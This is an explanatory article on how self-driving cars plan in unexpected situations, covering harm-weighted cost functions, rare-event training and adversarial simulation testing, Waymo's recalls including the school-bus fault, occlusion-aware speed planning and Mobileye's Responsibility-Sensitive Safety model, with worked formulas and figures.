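# How self-driving cars decide in unexpected situations, and how they are made to minimise harm

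## How a self-driving car decides, and what makes a situation unexpected

A self-driving car is a road vehicle that can do all of its own driving, at least on some roads and in some conditions. Its automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that drive it. Several times a second, the ADS reads its sensors, works out what is around the car, estimates where everything will be a few seconds later, and picks a path and a speed. Most of these choices are routine, but the hard ones come in situations that the designers did not foresee. In a few of those situations, somebody gets hurt whichever path the car takes.

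Self-driving cars already carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, claims in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that its fleet has covered more than 200 million driverless miles and meets one-in-a-million events every week.

### What "driverless" means

SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines the usual six-level scale of driving automation in *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). The scale runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation). A car's level depends on the roles its design gives to the human and the system, regardless of how well either performs.

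At Level 4, the ADS does the whole driving task within set limits, and no human has to stand ready to take over. These limits, called the operational design domain, are the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions its makers designed it for. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* gives two examples of such domains, freeway traffic jams and a single neighbourhood in good weather. A company can also change the domain after its cars are on the road. When Waymo's cars proved liable to enter flooded roads in spring 2026, the company added weather limits and updated the cars' maps as an interim remedy, according to the US road-safety regulator NHTSA.

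If the car cannot or should not continue, the ADS brings it to a minimal risk condition, meaning a stable, stopped state. A car stopped in a live freeway lane meets that definition but is still in danger, so the term can overstate how safe the car is. A writer for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) called the term ambiguous, and draft guidance for new United Nations rules, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, uses "mitigated risk conditions" instead.

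A car that has stopped or cannot determine how to proceed can also get remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere gives it information or advice but does not steer. The trade magazine Autonomous Vehicle International noted that the 2021 edition of the SAE standard defines this separately from remote driving, in which the person steers from a distance.

### One turn of the cycle

Suppose a car comes up behind a cyclist on a two-lane street. Its lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, gives the three-dimensional shape of the scene. Cameras add colour and text, such as the state of a traffic light, and radar tracks speed and keeps working in heavy rain or fog. (Not every company fits all three. Tesla relies on cameras.)

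Perception software then groups the readings into objects, gives each a label, a position and a velocity, and marks where the car could drive. A prediction stage forecasts how the objects will move over the next several seconds. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes this sequence as the classical design.

The car's forecast covers a range of possible movements for each road user. A cyclist, for example, will probably ride straight on but might swerve round a drain cover. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) used a neural network to predict each road user's most likely path, with a two-dimensional bell curve around it. The software compares that spread with the space the car would occupy to calculate the probability of a collision at each moment of each path the car might take.

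Now the planner, the part of the ADS that chooses path and speed, goes to work. In the algorithm that Geisslinger and his co-authors built, it does four things:

1. It generates many trajectories, each a candidate path with a speed at every point, and attaches to each one a risk for every road user.
2. It sorts them into validity levels. A trajectory that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk drops to a lower level.
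3. It scores those in the highest level that still has any members, using a cost function, a formula that adds up what the designers want to avoid: danger, delay, discomfort.
4. It executes the cheapest, and at the next time step begins again.

Squeezing past the cyclist immediately may exceed the risk limit. Staying behind takes longer but remains valid, so the car chooses that, and a control layer applies the brakes. A moment later the oncoming lane may be clear, and a wide overtake may score best. Because the car replans at every step, it never commits to a whole trajectory, and it can correct a mistake in the next cycle if there is enough road left.

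The car decides by filtering and sorting numbers, without considering whom to protect. Any such preference comes from what the cost function counts and how heavily it weighs each item, which people chose long before the trip.

### Separate modules, learned driving, and the place of rules

The cycle above is modular, meaning engineers build perception, prediction, planning and control as separate parts and can test, repair or replace one without changing the rest. This design is weakest where the parts connect. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes perception modules tuned to detection scores that have little to do with good planning, and planners that work from late or simplified versions of the sensor data.

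The alternative is end-to-end driving, in which engineers train one system to turn sensor input into driving output, mostly by having it imitate human drivers or by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a numerical reward. Some versions skip the middle of the cycle. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) gives the example of conditional imitation learning, in which a network maps a camera image, some measurements and a high-level command, such as "turn left", directly to an action. Once a car trained by imitation drifts from what the human drivers did, it reaches states that were rare in its training, and its errors compound. This is a known weakness of imitation, and it matters in unexpected situations.

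The contrast is less sharp than the names suggest, because many systems now called end-to-end still contain object lists, maps and forecasts, as Guan and colleagues point out. They count as end-to-end because training adjusts all of these to improve the final driving.

In a modular system, a programmer can write a rule such as "do not cross a red light" almost anywhere. The rule can remove trajectories before they are scored or heavily penalise them during scoring. A pure end-to-end network has no such line of code to edit, so the rule has to be applied as a penalty during training or to the finished output. Guan and colleagues list several methods that act on the output. A monitor can reject a trajectory that leaves the drivable area, breaks the speed limit or comes too close in time to another object. A fallback planner can take over and brake cautiously when confidence is low, and an emergency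 brake can act last.

All of these safeguards can be badly tuned. A monitor that is too strict stops the car from moving, while a lax one has little effect. An emergency brake that activates too often makes rear-end collisions more likely. A more fundamental limit is that a rule can test only what an earlier stage has represented. For example, a ban on leaving the drivable area won't keep the car out of a closed lane if perception has marked that lane as drivable.

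Waymo combines the two designs. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a largely learned system, trained end to end, that still produces explicit objects and road features, plus a separate onboard layer that checks each proposed trajectory. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice-president of onboard software, told the news site Axios that pure end-to-end systems had not met the company's safety bar. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are pursuing the end-to-end approach instead. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) cautions that the standards Waymo recommends would also protect its head start, and that the debate remains open.

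### Three kinds of surprise

*A familiar object behaves unexpectedly.* A girl walks along the pavement with her father, in plain view. She pulls her hand free and runs into the road after a dog. The sensors register her throughout and the label "pedestrian" is right. The fault is in the prediction, which a moment earlier had put most of the probability along the pavement. New readings correct it almost at once, and whether the car then stops in time depends on its speed and distance. (A child who emerges from behind a stopped vehicle, as one did before a Waymo car struck her in Santa Monica in January 2026, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), gives the ADS even less to work with.)

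*A familiar scene is misread.* At night a road crew has closed the right-hand lane of a freeway with a row of cones. A car in the next lane, stuck behind a slow lorry, detects each cone as a small object to steer round but does not recognise the row as a barrier. The gap between two cones is wide enough and the lane beyond is empty, so the trajectory through the gap scores best. This time recognition has failed, and the later steps have worked correctly from a wrong description. Waiting for the next cycle may not help, because each new reading shows the same empty lane.

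Something close to this happened on 18 May 2026, when seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction. Waymo then recalled 3,871 vehicles. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributed the defect to wrongly prioritising the avoidance of other freeway hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". Failing to recognise the zone is the fault in the invented example. Wrong prioritising is a scoring fault, where the car may have had the right description and still preferred the closed lane. An observer at the roadside could not tell the two faults apart, and repairing one would leave the other in place. Waymo's software update addressed both, and also slows the car when it detects that it may be in a construction zone.

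The flood recall a few weeks earlier is a clearer example of the later fault, in which the car detects a hazard but responds wrongly. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a car that had detected a possibly impassable flooded lane on a faster road "may slow but not stop".

*The system has no concept for the combination.* A recovery truck stands on one verge of a country road and is winching a car out of the ditch opposite. A steel cable runs across both lanes at bonnet height. The ADS labels the truck and the car correctly, and correctly forecasts that neither will move into the lane. But it has no category for two vehicles joined by something impassable. The few laser returns from the cable match none of its categories, and no term in the cost function refers to them. The failure appears at the scoring stage, where a disastrous trajectory scores well, but it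 originates in the set of categories the system was given by its designers or training data.

Other cases are similar but milder. Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026) mentions an earlier Waymo recall of cars that might mispredict the movement of a towed vehicle. Waymo's own example is a vehicle on fire, where the lane beside it may be physically clear but the sensible course is to turn round. To interpret what such a scene means, the company uses a vision-language model, trained on images and text together, though it concedes that these models are too slow for real-time control.

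Which of the three categories a situation falls into depends as much on the car as on the street. For an ADS whose training included no roadworks, the row of cones is in the same category as the winch cable.

### Harm, risk and three different aims

The aim to "minimise harm" is vague until harm is defined. In planning software, harm is the expected severity of injury to a person if a given collision happens. Geisslinger and colleagues rate it from 0 (no injury) to 1 (the greatest possible injury) and estimate it from the speeds and masses of those involved and the angle and place of impact. They leave out property damage and personal traits such as age and gender, and they choose not to rank death against lifelong disability.

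Risk is the probability of the collision multiplied by its harm:

R = p × H

A 1% chance of a collision with harm 0.8 and an 8% chance of one with harm 0.1 both have a risk of 0.008. The formula therefore treats them as equal, though many people would not.

It also matters who bears the risk. When a car hits a cyclist, the cyclist suffers nearly all of the harm, so a planner that accounts only for risk to its own passengers can neglect that harm. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) compared such a planner with one that balanced the risks of all road users, across 683 simulated scenarios. With the second planner, the car's own risk score rose by about 7.5% to 8.7%, while that of each other road user fell by 8.4% to 22.3%. The researchers set by hand how well other road users could anticipate the car, so the figures are better evidence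 for the direction of the effect than for its size on a real street.

A collision is unavoidable when every trajectory the car can still take ends in a collision. The car might have been able to avoid it half a second earlier, or if it had been travelling 10 km/h slower.

Even then, "do the least damage" can mean several things. In a simplified, invented example, the car has three trajectories left, and the outcome of each is certain.

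| Trajectory | Harm to each person struck | Collisions | Total harm | Worst harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | **1** | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.5, 0.1 | 2 | **0.6** | 0.5 |
| C | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 3 | 0.9 | **0.3** |

A planner that minimises the number of collisions chooses A, which injures one person very badly. A planner that minimises total injury chooses B. A planner that minimises the worst injury chooses C, which has the most collisions and the highest total injury. All three planners use the same information, so more sensor data would not resolve the difference between their choices.

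Counting collisions is the crudest of these aims because it treats a scraped wing mirror and a pedestrian's death as equal. The other two have serious defenders, and Geisslinger and colleagues include a version of each in their cost function. Their term for the worst injury ignores probability. Used alone, it would make the car choose a harm of 0.8 that is certain over a one-in-a-million chance of a harm of 0.9, which is a good reason to use it only alongside other terms, as they do.

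### Specifying and judging

People who must specify in advance what the car should do need answers to these questions, as do people who must judge after an event whether it did well.

A draft United Nations regulation would require an automated driving system (ADS) to perform at least as well as a competent human driver, as UN News (2026) reported. Manufacturers would have to show this through simulation, track tests and road trials before their cars enter service. They would also have to fit the cars with a data recorder and monitor them in service. The draft is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties to the underlying treaty on 30 July 2026, and the draft counts as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of them object.

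The person who specifies the car's behaviour has to pick a column of the table without knowing who will be in the road. This is the part of the job closest to value alignment, the problem of making a machine's objectives match what people want or ought to want from it. The same person also has to say what the car does when it meets something that fits none of its categories, such as a winch cable, and can't list every such object in advance. The person who judges the car's decision afterwards knows the outcome, and has to work back to what the ADS had detected and which trajectories were still open when it chose.

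## Finding rare situations and training for them

Developers can prepare a car for rare situations by driving more and fixing whatever goes wrong. A large fleet does encounter surprises this way, but fatal crashes are so rare that showing a car avoids them requires driving an enormous distance, and a neural network learns very little about rare situations from ordinary driving.

### The miles needed to prove safety

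RAND, a US policy research institute, published the standard calculation in 2016. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, began with the death rate on American roads in 2013, which was 1.09 per 100 million miles, or F = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile. Suppose a test fleet drives n miles and nobody dies. If the fleet were exactly as dangerous as human drivers, the probability of such a clean record would be (1 − F)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the fleet is no worse than human drivers, its makers need enough miles to bring that probability down to 5%:

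(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − F) ≈ −ln 0.05 / F ≈ 2.996 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

The approximation works because ln(1 − F) is almost exactly −F when F is tiny. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years.

This is a minimum, because it assumes no deaths. By the same reasoning, a single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. Measuring a death rate like the human one to within 20% would take 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles. Injuries are much easier to study. Americans suffer 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about four million injury-free miles would be enough.

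When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's fleet of 55 cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. By October 2025, according to NHTSA, Waymo's system had passed 100 million miles and was adding about two million a week, so 275 million is now within reach. But the calculation also assumes that the same software drives every mile, and developers keep changing it. An update can introduce a fault that earlier driving could not have revealed. In August 2025, a month after Waymo's fleet passed 100 million miles, a new release made its cars prone to driving past stopped school buses.

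### Why ordinary miles teach so little

People in the industry usually call the learning problem the "long tail" because many kinds of situation are each very rare but together occur regularly in a large fleet. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) argues that the problem comes from rarity itself, combined with the huge number of ways in which weather, roads and people can vary, and not from the shape of the distribution.

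Developers train a neural network by adjusting its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output. At each step, the training software takes a batch of examples and calculates a gradient for each one, which is the direction in which the parameters should move to improve the result. The software averages the gradients and moves the parameters slightly. A recording of one car following another at a steady distance contains almost no information about avoiding a crash, but its gradient is seldom exactly zero, so it shifts the parameters in some arbitrary direction. These shifts cancel out only over a very large number of examples.

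Suppose that one training example in a million contains a safety-critical event and that each batch holds 10,000 examples. About 99 batches in 100 will contain no such event, so the network's updates from those batches are only noise with respect to safety. In the remaining batch, the software averages one informative gradient with 9,999 uninformative ones.

Liu and Feng turn this into a theorem. Let ρ be the share of examples that are safety-critical, and let the rarity be r = −log₁₀ ρ, so that a one-in-a-million event has a rarity of 6. Then:

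variance using all examples ≥ 10ʳ × variance using only critical examples

At a rarity (r) of 6, the variance of the ordinary gradient estimate is at least a million times higher. Liu and Feng describe this growth as exponential, which is correct in terms of r. But because r is a logarithm, this lower bound rises in inverse proportion to the event's probability.

The theorem assumes that gradients from ordinary examples average out to zero, and that the typical size of a gradient doesn't depend on whether the example is critical. Liu and Feng accept that the second assumption is most plausible early in training, when the parameters are still close to random. The factor of a million follows from these assumptions, and nobody measured it in a real car. Even so, existing techniques for unbalanced data cope with ratios of up to about 1,000 to 1, while those in driving often exceed a million to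 1. The problem also gets harder as cars become safer, because they produce fewer critical events to learn from.

Before developers can train only on critical events, they have to decide which events are critical. An earlier version of the article, Liu and Feng's *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022), explains that crashes alone are not enough, because the network also needs near-misses in which the car avoided a crash to learn which actions work. Much of a recording that ends in a crash may also be uneventful, and any uneventful part belongs with the ordinary data.

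### Searching and altering recorded drives

Fleet logs are the first place to look for rare situations. Tesla proposed shadow mode, in which the software runs in the background while a human drives and flags moments when it would have acted differently. Liu and Feng note that the literature has no details on how well this works. Shadow mode misses any situation in which the human and the software would make the same mistake, and a driverless fleet has no human driver to compare the software with.

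Another approach is to score every recorded moment by the probability that a safety-critical event will follow within a set time. Bai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems*, call this probability "criticality". They found that existing methods of predicting it tended either to be too cautious or to overlook real events. It is hard to avoid both errors because critical moments are so rare. If one moment in a million is critical, a filter that catches every critical moment and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the ordinary ones will still produce about 1,000 false alarms for each real event. To reduce these errors, Bai and colleagues train in stages, raising the share of critical events in the data as they go.

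Once engineers have found a useful recording, they can alter it to create hundreds of tests. If the recording shows a cyclist wobbling while passing a parked van, the cyclist could swerve half a second earlier in one variant, the van door could open in another, and it could be raining in a third. The weak point of this method is simulating the other road users. If the car under test brakes where the original car did not, a simulated driver who only repeats the recorded path will run into the back of it. To avoid this, the simulator needs a model of how people react, and any errors in that model carry over into the test.

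Companies can also share the rare scenes they find, as Waymo did in 2025 with its end-to-end driving dataset of camera recordings. A strange scene often allows several sensible responses, so human raters scored different trajectories for each one, and a model does well if its trajectory is close to one they rated highly. This is fairer than judging a model by how closely it copies the original driver. But a dataset like this can include only the kinds of rare situation that somebody has already met and recognised.

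### Traffic trained to cause crashes

Simulation lets engineers create dangerous events instead of waiting for them, but they first have to decide what counts as a failure. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) gives the example of a car that runs a red light to escape an out-of-control truck coming up behind it. Whether that is correct depends on how much danger the car creates for other people. The researchers therefore measured the shortest time to collision during each simulated drive, rather than grading the drive as a pass or a fail, and estimated the probability that this time would fall below a safety threshold.

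If simulated traffic behaves normally, though, crashes are as rare in the simulator as on the road. Importance sampling gets round this by staging dangerous behaviour more often than it really occurs and then correcting the result. *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021) uses this formula:

P(crash) = Σ P(crash | x) × [P(x) / q(x)] × q(x)

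Here x is everything the surroundings do during a test, P(x) is how often that happens in normal traffic, and q(x) is how often the simulator stages it. The fraction in the middle corrects for the difference between these two frequencies. If a certain kind of cut-in happens once in 10,000 real encounters and the simulator stages it once in 10, each crash it causes counts as a thousandth of a crash.

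The hard part is choosing which dangerous behaviour to stage. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained a neural network to do it. The curse of rarity affected the training too, since most of what simulated traffic does has no bearing on a crash. They therefore removed every moment at which a crash was not close from the training data and joined the remaining moments into a shorter chain. The reward at the end of a drive then reaches the decisions that led to it without passing through long stretches of uneventful driving.

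In one experiment, the network controlled the eight vehicles nearest to the car under test. Each vehicle had 33 possible actions every tenth of a second, and the network earned 20 points whenever the tested car crashed. The method removed 80.5% of the drives entirely and 99.3% of all time steps, leaving only the critical 0.7%. The theorem implies that this cut variance by a factor of about 140, far less than the million in the illustrative example but enough to make learning possible. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which used all the data, got stuck from the start, while the dense version learned to cause more crashes.

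Feng and colleagues then used the approach to measure a crash rate. On a simulated two-lane highway, most vehicles drove normally, and the network chose which one would make a hostile move and when. Each test covered 400 metres.

| | Normal simulated traffic | Trained traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Tests needed for the same precision | 190 million | 91,000 on average |
| Crashes before correction | about 1 in 6.3 million tests | about 1 in 310 tests |

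After correction, the two methods gave the same crash rate, and the trained traffic reached it about 2,100 times faster. The reported speed-ups across all experiments ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 times. The experiments included tests of a real car driving on a physical track among virtual vehicles.

The speed-up applies to testing, and the car does not improve until its developers use the failures to change it. The result also matches normal traffic only as simulated, which may differ from real traffic. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* gives the example of a roundabout. If the simulator gets the distances between circulating and entering cars wrong, it can underestimate how often they collide, which makes the car under test look safer than it is.

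The trained vehicles can also create only some kinds of surprise. They can only accelerate, brake and change lanes, so they are good at producing familiar objects that behave unexpectedly, but they cannot produce unfamiliar hazards, such as a winch cable stretched across the road.

### Generated worlds

A world model can produce stranger scenes. It is a neural network that generates what a car's sensors would record and updates the scene as the car moves. In 2026, Waymo presented a world model that generates camera and lidar data together. Engineers can describe the scene they want in words, so they can test the car in conditions the fleet has never recorded.

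Generated scenes complement adversarial traffic. They can show whether a car copes with an elephant on a freeway, but they add nothing to an estimate of its overall crash rate. Making that estimate with importance sampling requires knowing how often an event happens in reality, and nobody has a reliable figure for elephants on freeways. The physics may also be wrong in ways that are hard to spot. If the model draws floodwater that looks right but gives unrealistic lidar returns, the car may learn to recognise those returns. Somebody also still has to think of the scenes, or write a program to come up with them.

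### Driving models that reason in language

All these methods add examples of rare events. Liu and Feng also discuss building a system that needs fewer examples. People typically learn to drive in under 100 hours, largely because they already know what ropes, fires and children are. Vision-language models, of the kind Waymo uses to interpret a vehicle on fire, contain some of this general knowledge. Liu and Feng consider them promising for that reason, but warn that they also produce false information.

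NVIDIA, the chip maker, designed its Alpamayo family of models this way. An Alpamayo model takes in camera images and produces a short written explanation and a trajectory. For the row of cones, the explanation might be that the cones close the right-hand lane and the car should stay behind the lorry.

NVIDIA trained the first of these models, Alpamayo-R1, on explanations linked to particular driving decisions. It then used reinforcement learning to reward good explanations and agreement between the explanation and the trajectory. NVIDIA's researchers reported that the model planned better in difficult scenes than a version that produced only trajectories.

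This is evidence that training with explanations helps, but it doesn't establish that the explanation causes the action. The model could produce a trajectory for other reasons and then write an explanation to fit, and a reward for agreement would encourage that just as much as reasoning that determines the trajectory. A more direct test is to keep the images the same, change the written explanation from "the lane is closed" to "the lane is open", and see whether the trajectory changes.

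Neither result would be fully reassuring. If the trajectory stays the same, the explanation does not control the car and could mislead an investigator who relies on it after a crash. If the trajectory changes, the reasoning does control the car, so a false sentence in it would affect the driving too. Developers would then need a separate check on the trajectory, such as the rule-based monitors that many learned systems already have.

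### The school-bus recall

After correcting a rare failure, a developer still needs to know whether the correction works beyond the recorded cases. Waymo's trouble with school buses is a useful example because the company published a specific cause and regulators kept watching afterwards.

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta went round a stopped bus while students were getting off. NHTSA thought similar incidents were highly likely to have happened before, given the number of miles the fleet was driving.

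Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). It had designed its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, including school buses. This feature caused no such trouble until the August 2025 release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. The software then sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on to clear the path. Both the feature and the attempt to improve prediction were reasonable, but the interaction between them caused the fault.

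Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then continued before the stop arm had retracted. Its engineers identified the cause in October and updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer prioritises clearing the way over staying stopped for the bus. In December, Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions linked to the fault.

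Shepardson (2025) reports in *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses* that Waymo believed the updates had "meaningfully improved performance". Waymo also declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

Austin school officials pointed to at least three more incidents after the update (The Washington Times, 2025). The district had counted 19 by late November, when NHTSA official Topka (2025) asked Waymo in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether it had a suitable fix. By January the count was 23 (Education Week, 2026). The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, is examining the Austin incidents, including two on 12 and 14 January.

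In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, numbered RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after the date Waymo reported the remedy complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The agency will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents, but has not concluded that the remedy failed. Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

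The fact that most incidents came after the update is weaker evidence against the fix than it sounds. The first known case came only eight weeks before the update was finished, while almost a year passed between the update and the query. If the earlier incidents all fell within those eight weeks, just over half of the total would still come after a fix that cut the weekly rate to a sixth. A growing fleet would raise that share further. Outsiders would need the number of incidents and the number of encounters with stopped buses to calculate a rate, but NHTSA has not published its total incident count, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) pointed out.

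Waymo's figure also has limits. A violation leads to a citation only if somebody records it and the police act on it, and the 22 September case led to no citation. The months since March include the summer holidays, when few school buses run. The absence of citations is consistent with a real improvement, but it doesn't rule out further incidents.

The cause of the later incidents matters more than their number. If the cars were still moving off to get out of the bus's way, the repair was incomplete. If they failed to notice the stop arm, the repair may have worked but left a separate fault unfixed. As with the closed freeway lanes, both faults would look the same from the roadside. Waymo could tell them apart by replaying each incident and changing the stop arm, the lights, the bus's position and the traffic behind, both one at a time and in combination, including combinations its engineers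 had not used when they wrote the fix.

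## Setting speed and distance for people the car cannot yet see

Training on rare events helps a car respond to something it has detected, but its sensors cannot detect a child hidden behind a parked van. Once she steps out, the planner has few options left, and what happens to her depends mostly on how fast the car was already going and how much room it had left beside the van. When another object hides a road user, engineers call it occlusion, and a planner has to allow for it before any emergency begins.

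### The highest speed that still allows a stop

Let d be the gap between the car's front bumper and the line along which the child will cross, at the moment the sensors can first see her. The car keeps its speed v for a reaction time t and then brakes at a constant rate b. The distance it needs to stop is:

d = vt + v²/(2b)

Solving for v gives the highest speed from which the car can stop within the gap:

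v = b(−t + √(t² + 2d/b))

A car that reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s², a hard stop on a dry road, can stop within a 6-metre gap from about 16 mph and within a 4-metre gap from about 13 mph. If a wet road limits braking to 4 m/s², the car can travel at only 13 mph to stop within 6 metres.

Under the same dry-road assumptions, a car that is going too fast hits the child at these speeds:

| Speed when the child appears | 4 m gap | 6 m gap | 10 m gap |
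|---|---|---|---|
| 15 mph | 9 mph | stops | stops |
| 17 mph | 13 mph | 5 mph | stops |
| 20 mph | 18 mph | 13 mph | stops |
| 25 mph | 24 mph | 21 mph | 13 mph |

With a gap of 6 metres, driving at 20 mph instead of 17 raises the impact speed by about 8 mph. Each metre of braking takes a fixed amount off the square of the speed, so a small increase in starting speed causes a larger increase in impact speed. The faster car also covers more of the gap before its brakes act.

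Quicker reactions help only to a limited extent. Even a car that braked the instant the child appeared could stop within 6 metres only if it was travelling at about 20.5 mph or less.

The gap depends on the car's position in the road. Say the child stands 1 metre beyond the corner of the van and half a metre in from its outer side. By similar triangles, a roof sensor passing 2 metres out from the van's side first has a clear line to her when it is 4 metres short of the corner. Moving the car half a metre further out increases that distance to 5 metres and means the child has half a metre further to run. If oncoming traffic prevents the car from moving over, it can only adjust its speed.

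### Planning for people who may not be there

The simplest way to plan for people the car cannot yet see is a fixed rule. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes one for a simulated car that passes a parked vehicle with a pedestrian behind it. The car slows at a gentle 2 m/s² to 4 m/s (9 mph) before its front bumper reaches the parked vehicle, and holds that speed as it approaches the hidden area. From 25 mph, it has to start slowing about 27 metres before the parked vehicle. At 4 m/s it can stop in about 2.3 metres, given the reaction time and braking assumed above.

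Each of these simulated drives is paired with one in which nobody steps out. The car approaches in the same way in both, because it cannot distinguish them until the pedestrian appears. Slowing down is still correct when nobody steps out, even though it turns out to be unnecessary.

The delay adds up on a street lined with parked cars. Driving 400 metres at 4 m/s (about 9 mph) takes 100 seconds, compared with 36 seconds at 25 mph.

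A planner can also insert virtual hazards, imaginary road users placed wherever a real one could be hiding, and brake for them as needed. *OnCue* (2026) tests a planner that puts virtual hazards near parked vehicles and in crossing lanes. It compares this planner with one that drives more slowly everywhere, tuned so that both cover the same median distance in four seconds when nobody is hiding. To match the first planner, the second had to aim for only 30% of its normal speed. This suggests that virtual hazards slow a car a great deal in these scenes, which the researchers chose for their blocked views. An ordinary trip would contain fewer of them.

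As a control, *OnCue* also tested the planner in simulation with the occlusion removed. The planner then dropped its virtual hazards except for vehicles beyond sensor range, and its collision rate matched an ordinary planner's for every class of target. Any advantage it has when the view is blocked therefore comes from how it treats hidden areas.

A more precise method keeps track of where a hidden person could be. Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova (2026), in *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst*, combine two techniques:

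1. Reachability analysis starts with every place where someone could be hiding. At each step, the software expands that set by the distance a person or vehicle could have moved, and removes any area the sensors now show to be empty.
2. A tree of plans covers what the car may see next. One branch handles somebody appearing and another handles the view opening up on an empty road. The car follows a first stretch that keeps both branches safe.

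Suppose the car has watched the gap between two parked vans for two seconds and nobody has crossed it. A person who was behind the first van cannot have walked through the gap to the second during that time. The planner can therefore rule out some places where a pedestrian might be, and the car can drive faster than if the planner treated every blocked view as new. Nyberg and colleagues report that their method guarantees collision avoidance with less unnecessary caution, and they demonstrate it in a simulated scenario.

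Any such guarantee depends on assuming a limit to what the hidden person might do. The pedestrians in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel* move at up to 2.8 m/s. If the car's side passes 1 metre from a row of parked vehicles, a child moving at that speed needs 0.36 seconds to reach the car's path. The car takes 0.3 seconds to react, so it can brake for only about 0.06 seconds and slow by roughly 1 mph. A planner required to have the car stopped before any such child could reach its path would have to pass the whole row at less than 1 mph.

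Planners therefore have to leave out some possibilities, and somebody has to decide which ones.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Three researchers at Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems, proposed a formal way to make that decision, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017). RSS starts from the legal duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others, and turns it into constraints on how a car may accelerate, brake and steer. It aims to ensure that the car never causes a crash and can make up for reasonable mistakes by others. It does not promise to prevent every crash, because a car boxed in by traffic on a motorway cannot guarantee that nobody will hit it.

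The model formalises five rules:

1. Don't run into the vehicle ahead.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Treat right of way as something other people give you, and never take it by force.
4. Take care where visibility is limited.
5. If you can avoid a crash without causing another, do so.

The first rule becomes a minimum following distance. The worst case is that the front car brakes as hard as the model allows while the rear car is still accelerating, and that the rear car then brakes only gently:

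d_min = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The rear car might accelerate at up to a during that time and will then brake at b_min or harder. The front car might brake at up to b_max. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

Take two cars that are both travelling at 15 m/s (about 34 mph), with a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of 3 m/s², minimum braking of 4 m/s² and front-car braking of 8 m/s²:

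d_min = 7.5 + 0.375 + 34.03 − 14.06 ≈ 28 metres

At that speed, 28 metres is a gap of just under two seconds. If the rear car is guaranteed to brake at 8 m/s² instead of 4, the distance falls to 11 metres. If its planner assumes the front car can stop instantly, the distance rises to 42 metres. The traffic is the same in all three cases, so the nearly fourfold difference comes entirely from the assumptions.

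Under RSS, a situation is dangerous when the distance falls below the minimum, and the rear car must then make a "proper response". It may accelerate at no more than *a* during its response time, and must then brake at b_min or harder until the distance is safe again. Two cars can't collide without first entering a dangerous situation, and a proper response ends every dangerous situation before contact. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues repeat this argument for each dangerous situation to prove that the rear car never hits the front one. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) later checked the car-following case with theorem-proving software and confirmed that no collision occurs within the model.

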